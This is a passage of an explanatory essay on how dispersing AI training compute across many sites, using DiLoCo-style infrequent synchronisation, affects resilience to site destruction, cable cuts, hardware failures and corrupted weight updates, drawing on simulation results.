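If a developer spread its compute evenly over 23 sites, destroying one would remove about 4% of its compute. This would set the developer back about six days, compared with three months for losing a site with half its compute, assuming the same growth rates. A training run using DiLoCo could continue, but one that synchronised the sites at every step would stop until engineers removed the missing site from the network.

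Google built its newer version of DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue without failed chips.

The cables would be easier to attack than the campuses. They run for thousands of kilometres that nobody can guard, and a saboteur could cut one without an obvious act of war. If the cables form a loop, data can go the other way round after one cut, but two cuts divide the sites into separate groups. Brief outages would do little harm to a run that synchronises rarely. In the simulations in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), sites that missed 2% of the exchanges produced a model about as good as with perfect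 links. The final error was 2–4% higher when sites missed 10% of the exchanges, and 16% higher when they missed about 25% in long outages. The model had only 22,000 parameters, so these figures are at most a rough guide to frontier training.

Corrupted updates are more dangerous than missing ones. Reddy also trained a small language model and introduced errors into the few bits that set the scale of each block of numbers. An error rate of one in a million ruined the run. Operators can protect against accidental errors by checking each message and discarding damaged ones. These checks wouldn't stop an intruder who controlled the software that combines the updates, because every site would accept the altered weights as genuine. Dispersal protects a developer from missiles much better than from hackers or insiders, since all its sites belong to the same company and are controlled by the same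 system.
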